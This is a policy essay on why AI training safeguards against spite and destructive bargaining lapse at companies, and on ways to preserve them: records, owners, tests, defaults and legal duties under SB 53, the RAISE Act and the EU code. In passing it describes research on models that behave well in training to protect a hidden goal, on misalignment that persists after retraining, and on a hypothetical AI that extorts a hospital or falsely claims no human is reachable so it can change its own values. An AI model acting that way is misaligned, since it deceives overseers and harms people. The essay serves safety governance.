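SPIs could also have a product reason. The Center plans to test whether current models make irreversible commitments without considering better options, which a business wouldn't want its purchasing agent to do either. But the business could solve its problem by having a person sign every contract. That wouldn't change the model's tendency to commit too quickly, which might carry over to a later system that acts without a human signature.

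No developer appears to have publicly adopted a policy on SPIs since April. The Center reported in its summer update that work on SPIs had continued. Its research overview describes a newer post on theory, which argues that researchers are wrong to assume that bargaining agents will settle into an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy alone. The Center also worries that crude measures to protect SPIs could backfire, for instance by delaying commitments that would have made SPIs possible. A company that waits for firmer advice therefore isn't necessarily ignoring the problem.

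### How far refusals are a fair analogy

The refusals that developers relaxed in 2025 are an imperfect guide to what would happen to these safeguards. Users complained about refusals, but they never see a scoring rule or an extra line in the training prompts. Pressure to remove or weaken a training step comes from engineers at the company who want higher scores or a simpler training process, and it may be fairly weak while the step takes few resources.

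OpenAI's safe completions are the better comparison because they served the recorded purpose of refusals with fewer drawbacks for users. Similarly, an output filter could replace safeguards against spite, and tests that models can't cheat on could replace inoculation. But if the company had recorded only hostility or cheating as the reason for these safeguards, the replacements would serve that recorded purpose without meeting the s-risk advocates' aims.

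Refusals provide much less evidence about how safeguards lapse, because a published rule stays in force until someone rewrites it, whereas a training step has to be repeated for every new model. Suppose, for example, that a team carries the scoring rule over to each new model with a probability of 0.8. The chance that the rule is still there for the sixth new model is about 26 per cent. The company reaches that model in six years if it trains one a year, but in two if it trains three a year. Faster releases would therefore shorten the life of the safeguard even if nobody became more careless.

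Habit could instead keep a safeguard in place. Engineers often copy settings they don't understand, so a scoring rule buried in shared code might last longer than one that people argue about. The probability that it survives could then be close to 1 until the company rebuilds its training process. A lapse may also do no harm at first. If the company stops making its models bargain against one another, it no longer needs the scoring rule. But a team that brings back the bargaining three years later may not know the rule existed.

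Advocacy groups can also lose the people who could remind a company why a safeguard exists. The Center on Long-Term Risk lost its executive director in January 2025 and its research director that August. The executive director had co-written the proposals on spite, and the research director had worked on emergent misalignment. The organisation continued its empirical and conceptual work, but a company would have been taking a risk if it had relied on a contact at a small charity as its only record of a safeguard's purpose.

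How much a lapsed safeguard matters depends on how models acquire their goals. Macé and colleagues consider the possibility that a model picks up rough motives early in training, some of which harden into a lasting goal, and then behaves well in training to protect that goal. If a scoring rule kept spite out of those early motives, the benefit would last after the company dropped the rule. But if early motives have no lasting effect, the goal will depend on what training rewards overall, and the company would have to avoid rewarding spite throughout. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that developers can shape a misaligned AI's goals in either case.

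A little evidence suggests that traits can survive later training. Dubiński and colleagues took versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after learning to write insecure code, and trained them on 10,000 harmless conversations. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the prompt resembled the coding examples, they did so 0.41 per cent of the time, about ten times as often. This was a bad trait acquired in fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence about whether a good disposition from early training would last.

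A developer can usually restore a refusal in a model that is already in use, with a new policy, a filter or further training. But if spite becomes fixed early in training, restoring the scoring rule afterward would be too late for that model. The next model would need the rule again from the start, unless the developer built it from the old one, in which case it might inherit the old model's spite or lack of it.

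A lapse in the use of surrogate goals may be even harder to repair. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks they arguably work only if a developer installs them before its AI makes any other bargaining commitments. If one generation of AI systems went without them and locked in its demands, restoring them in the next might not help.

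## Ways to make a safeguard outlast its first reason

A developer may get only one chance to install a surrogate goal, so it has to protect that safeguard before anyone considers removing it. Most measures that could help are ordinary office procedures. Some change what an engineer reads before deleting a rule, some require her to consult a colleague, and a few make the deletion embarrassing or illegal.

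### Recording and checking every purpose

The easiest measure is to write every purpose of a safeguard beside it, in the training code as well as in any log. This can raise *w*, the weight the developer gives the advocates' purpose in the keep-or-remove rule, among staff who never met the advocates. Writing the purposes down takes minutes, but getting an unfamiliar one approved may take much longer. OpenAI reports that its staff often reached real consensus on the Model Spec once they described the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. They were mostly discussing aims that people at the company already shared, so an advocate with a less familiar aim will probably find agreement harder to reach.

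A record is useless if nobody sees it at the right moment. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way of complying with the AI Act. The code's text, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions about severe risks, but lets them leave the information scattered and compile it when the regulator asks. That may satisfy a regulator, but an engineer tidying up old code won't see the information. Records also lose their value if people list every worthy purpose they can think of, because readers stop believing any of them.

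A company can go further and require whoever removes a safeguard to say, for each recorded purpose, what will serve it afterwards or why it no longer matters. The removal can't go ahead until every purpose has an answer, even if nobody objects. The engineer at the bargaining company could say that her filter would protect the brand, but she would have no answer for spite. The EU code has a similar rule for security. A signatory that departs from one of the listed protections against model theft must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective and explain to the regulator how it does so.

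The check slows down every removal, including sensible ones, and staff who find it tiresome will fill in the form without thinking or describe the removal as a clean-up. It also doesn't stop safeguards from lapsing because people forget them, since it applies only when someone asks permission to remove one.

### Tests, owners and defaults

A developer can catch a lapse by testing every new model for the property the safeguard protects. Customer complaints can show whether a negotiator is rude. A spite test would show how readily it gives something up just to make another party worse off. If engineers lost the scoring rule while rebuilding the training process, the test results could show a rise in spite even if everyone had forgotten the rule. The developer would then see the advocates' benefit, S, in the same meeting as the running cost.

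Researchers don't yet have a good test for spite, partly because sensible deterrence can look like it. A crude test might let the model give up one point to take three from another player who has cooperated, in the last round of a game and with nobody else watching, so that the punishment can't deter anyone. Even this test could miss a rare trait. A model that does this in 1 per cent of games has about a 5 per cent chance of never doing it in 300 games, but at the same rate it would act spitefully about 10,000 times in a million negotiations. The test would also need prompts that resemble the training data, since some bad traits appear only with such prompts.

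A company can respond to a bad result by changing the standard instead of the model. With its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that uses a few examples to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. When training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats the conflict as a serious bug, but says it may adjust either the behaviour or the Spec to resolve it. Changing the Spec will sometimes be right, but somebody has to argue for changing the model when that is the better answer.

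A company can give a safeguard a named owner, who can object just before a change that would remove it ships. The company has to pay part of a salary and give the owner some authority, and the owner may go on defending a safeguard that has stopped being useful. Owners also leave, so the company should name a post and a deputy rather than a person. An owner who answers to the team that wants the safeguard removed won't help much. The EU code presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that the executive who monitors risk management doesn't also run research or product development.

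Making a safeguard the default reduces the risk that people will forget to apply it. The company could build absolute scoring into its shared training code, so that it applies whenever models compete unless someone switches it off. If this raised the chance of carrying the rule over to each new model from 0.8 to 0.97, the chance that the sixth new model still had it would rise from about 26 to 83 per cent. Engineers would have to maintain the default and make exceptions for methods that need zero-sum scoring, such as debate. The rule wouldn't cover a new training stage outside the shared code, and one rewrite of that code could remove it from every model at once. Defaults also preserve bad settings as reliably as good ones, because people seldom question settings they didn't choose.

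### A record for a spite test

The invented record below combines several of these measures. It would fit on half a page beside the code that runs the test.

| | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | Before each release, the model plays 3,000 games in which it can pay one point to take three from a player who has cooperated. The team publishes internally how often it pays. |
| Product purpose | Customers lose money if a negotiating agent turns down a good deal to hurt the other side. |
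| Long-term purpose | A much more powerful successor that wants to harm others could cause suffering on an enormous scale. This is a conjecture. It is the main reason of the researcher who proposed the test. |
| Owner | Head of model behaviour research, who doesn't report to the product team. Deputy: head of safety testing. |
| Review | Once a year, before any change in how models compete in training, and whenever a model pays in more than 0.5 per cent of games. |
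| Grounds for ending | A better test has run beside this one on two successive models and caught everything it caught. Or the company no longer sells negotiating agents, and repeated experiments have failed to produce spite by any route the team knows. Or good evidence shows that reducing spite makes conflict worse. |
| Not enough on its own | A filter that hides hostile messages, or a run of clean results. |

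The last row is there because someone will eventually point to three years of clean results and ask why the company still pays for the test. A working scoring rule should produce clean results, so they can't show that the rule or the test is unnecessary. They might justify running fewer games, and the owner should be free to agree to that.

Calling the long-term purpose a conjecture makes it easier to attack, but it also protects the record's credibility. A reader who discovers that the evidence is thin, when the record didn't admit it, may distrust the rest of it. This candour makes approval harder to get at the start, since a manager who would happily approve the product purpose may not want her name on a document about enormous suffering.

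### Promises to the public

The company could also promise to publish the test result with every new model. This would raise R, the burden of removal, because outsiders would notice if the company stopped. OpenAI similarly says that published rules constrain change by requiring it to be explicit. Outsiders could also check whether a number appears with each release more easily than they could check a promise to avoid spite.

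A promise like this is hard to get because the company would have to admit that its models might be spiteful and give up some freedom to change course. Even if a company makes the promise, it may not keep it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave up or narrowed public commitments that were far better known than a spite test would be, and if few people follow the test's results, few will notice when the company stops publishing them.

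### Legal duties when a framework changes

California, New York and the EU have begun to turn some safety promises into legal duties. All three rely on safety frameworks, which are documents describing how developers assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies its framework rules to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, in the amended text published by the New York State Senate, uses the same thresholds. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

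| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a "material" change | Same | Explain how and why in a changelog for every update, and give the regulator an unredacted copy within five business days |
| Routine review | Every year | Every year | At least every 12 months |
| Breaking one's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | No fines in the code itself |

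In both states a developer must follow the framework it has published. If the bargaining company put its spite test in the framework, it couldn't lawfully drop the test without revising the document. This adds little to R in money, since a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of even the smallest company covered. Having to explain the change publicly may matter more. A notice like Google's in 2025, which didn't mention the bans it was removing, would be hard to defend as a justification for removing them. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, also bans materially misleading statements about compliance.

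Neither state requires a company's justification to be a good one, or to address the purposes of what it removed. California's law also doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so a company could decide that removing one test among dozens is immaterial and not disclose it. Because a company may publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change, outsiders may first hear of the removal when it is already in effect.

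The EU code comes closer to requiring a check before a company removes a safeguard. A signatory reports to the regulator on each model and explains why its risks are acceptable. If it then makes a deliberate change that materially alters how the model tends to behave, it must reassess the risks and update the report before releasing the changed version. This duty depends on the company's tests, though, and if they don't measure spite, dropping the scoring rule would look like routine tuning.

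Two other parts of the code resemble the worked record. Signatories must state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold, and update the report if one occurs. They must also describe how a new model's training differs from that of their earlier models. This could expose a lapse, but the description can be too general to mention an individual scoring rule. Signatories must also keep a detailed description of each model's safety measures for at least ten years after its release, which is longer than most employees will stay.

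### Spite and destructive bargaining under these laws

None of the three texts requires a spite test. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, including acts without meaningful human oversight that would be extortion or murder if a person committed them. An incident would probably qualify if an AI system threatened to cut off a hospital's electricity unless it got a larger share, then did so and killed 60 patients. A developer could therefore present a measure against destructive bargaining as part of managing catastrophic risk.

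But it could also leave the measure out, arguing that spite is too speculative to be a foreseeable risk. A negotiator that only spoils deals falls outside the definition. The suffering of simulated minds probably does too, because neither state's law clearly treats such minds as people. These laws could apply less clearly to the worst outcome that s-risk researchers fear than to a single lethal blackout.

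The EU code is broader. It covers systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, and lists "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems" as a possible source, so signatories have to consider conflict when they look for risks. It also lists damage to non-human welfare among the possible harms. But conflict isn't one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A spiteful model could come under loss of control if people could no longer direct it or shut it down. The code's examples of safety measures include filtering out training data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, which is close to one of the proposed remedies for spite. The code therefore supports including a spite test but probably doesn't require one.

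California's law might help the owner of a spite test that is already in a developer's framework. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report violations, which include a developer breaking its own framework. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. An engineer on the training team who noticed that the test was gone might not be covered by these protections, so the choice of owner could matter legally.

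Law has weaknesses too. It takes years to pass, and attaching legal duties to a framework gives cautious lawyers a reason to put little in it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In April 2026, the law firm DWT warned in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* that both state laws could be prime targets under an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge burdensome state rules on AI. In Europe, a signatory can withdraw from the code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but it would still have to comply with the AI Act another way.

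### Whether it is honest to give only the familiar reason

Whether to record every purpose is also a question of honesty. An advocate who tells a product team that spiteful negotiators lose customers money deceives nobody if the claim is true and is enough to justify the change. The team can check the claim, and it gets the benefit it was promised. People at work seldom list all their motives, and a colleague who proposes a shorter meeting to save money doesn't have to add that she also finds the meetings dull.

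But motives matter more when they affect what the other person is agreeing to. The researcher's fear affects which replacements for the scoring rule would be adequate and what she will probably ask for next. If the manager would have designed the safeguard differently or asked for a second opinion after hearing the main reason, the researcher misled her about the decision by keeping quiet, even though everything the researcher said was true. A partner who has worked closely with the researcher for years could reasonably feel more misled than a stranger would.

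Discovery can also damage other proposals. Suppose the researcher plans five proposals over several years. Each has a 60 per cent chance of adoption if she gives only the familiar reason and a 40 per cent chance if she gives both, so she can expect three adoptions by keeping quiet and two by being open. Suppose also that the company may learn of her main reason after the first proposal, and would then have only a 10 per cent chance of approving each of the other four. Keeping quiet still leads to more expected adoptions unless the chance of discovery is above 50 per cent. It may well be that high in this field, since s-risk researchers publish their aims online under their own names. The calculation also leaves out the suspicion that would fall on her colleagues' proposals, and the risk that the company might reopen safeguards it had already adopted.

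One advocate on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested describing s-risk work in more cheerful terms, such as distributing the gains from AI fairly so that no sizeable share of future beings suffers extremely. The advocate added that a detailed explanation should follow, to avoid being dishonest. The suggestion was meant for people who find the subject too sad to work on, but the same approach applies at least as well to a company being asked to change its training.

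The principle doesn't specify when to give the explanation. If it comes after approval, the manager may feel that the researcher tricked her, and she can't easily undo a finished training run. It seems fairer to lead with the familiar reason and put the full explanation in the record before anyone signs it. The manager then needs to know that the main purpose exists, but she doesn't have to agree with it. An advocate who believes that millions of future beings are at stake may find this too scrupulous, but if she delayed the explanation, she would be relying on her own judgement of a conjecture that the company had no chance to question.

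### When a lasting rule is a mistake

The measures described above can also protect a bad safeguard. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a strict ban on an AI changing its values without human approval could rule out a surrogate goal once nobody is left to approve it. Yet such a ban would be an obvious candidate for every one of these measures, because its purpose is easy to state, the company could test for breaches, safety staff would gladly take responsibility for it, and regulators worried about loss of control would approve of it.

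The Center's proposed exception covers only a surrogate goal adopted when the AI can't possibly check in with humans, and the Center thinks the exception would add very little risk of misalignment. Safety teams might reply that an AI with bad intentions could persuade itself that no human was available, or call some other change a surrogate goal, so the developer would need a way to verify both that no human was available and that the change was a surrogate goal. People can have this argument much more easily while drafting the ban than after building tests, training defaults and perhaps a legal filing around it.

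Spite reduction could be a mistake, since Macé and colleagues consider it only moderately more likely to do good than harm. Suppose a safeguard has a 60 per cent chance of doing good, and otherwise does as much harm each year as it would have done good. The table uses invented lifetimes to compare making the safeguard hard to remove under any circumstances with giving it a record that includes grounds for removing it.

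| | Average life if useful | Average life if harmful | Expected net benefit, in useful years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 0.7 |
| Hard to remove in all cases | 10 years | 10 years | 2.0 |
| Record with grounds for ending | 6.7 years | 2 years | 3.2 |

The record does best here even though it protects a useful safeguard for less time. If a harmful safeguard did twice as much damage each year, making it hard to remove would turn a loss of 0.7 useful years into a loss of 2, while the record would still give a gain of 2.4. This depends on someone discovering that the safeguard is harmful. For an s-risk measure, that evidence may come very late or never, and then the record would protect good and bad safeguards about equally.

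Some people who write rules for AI already plan for those rules to change. OpenAI wants its Model Spec to be able to change without becoming "an unstable moving target". The chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. The Commission has promised a review at least that often. One of the Center on Long-Term Risk's projects is a checklist to help developers avoid accidentally ruling out safe Pareto improvements. The Center says it may drop the checklist if most of the danger turns out to come from things a checklist can't fix, such as a general race between AI systems to commit first.
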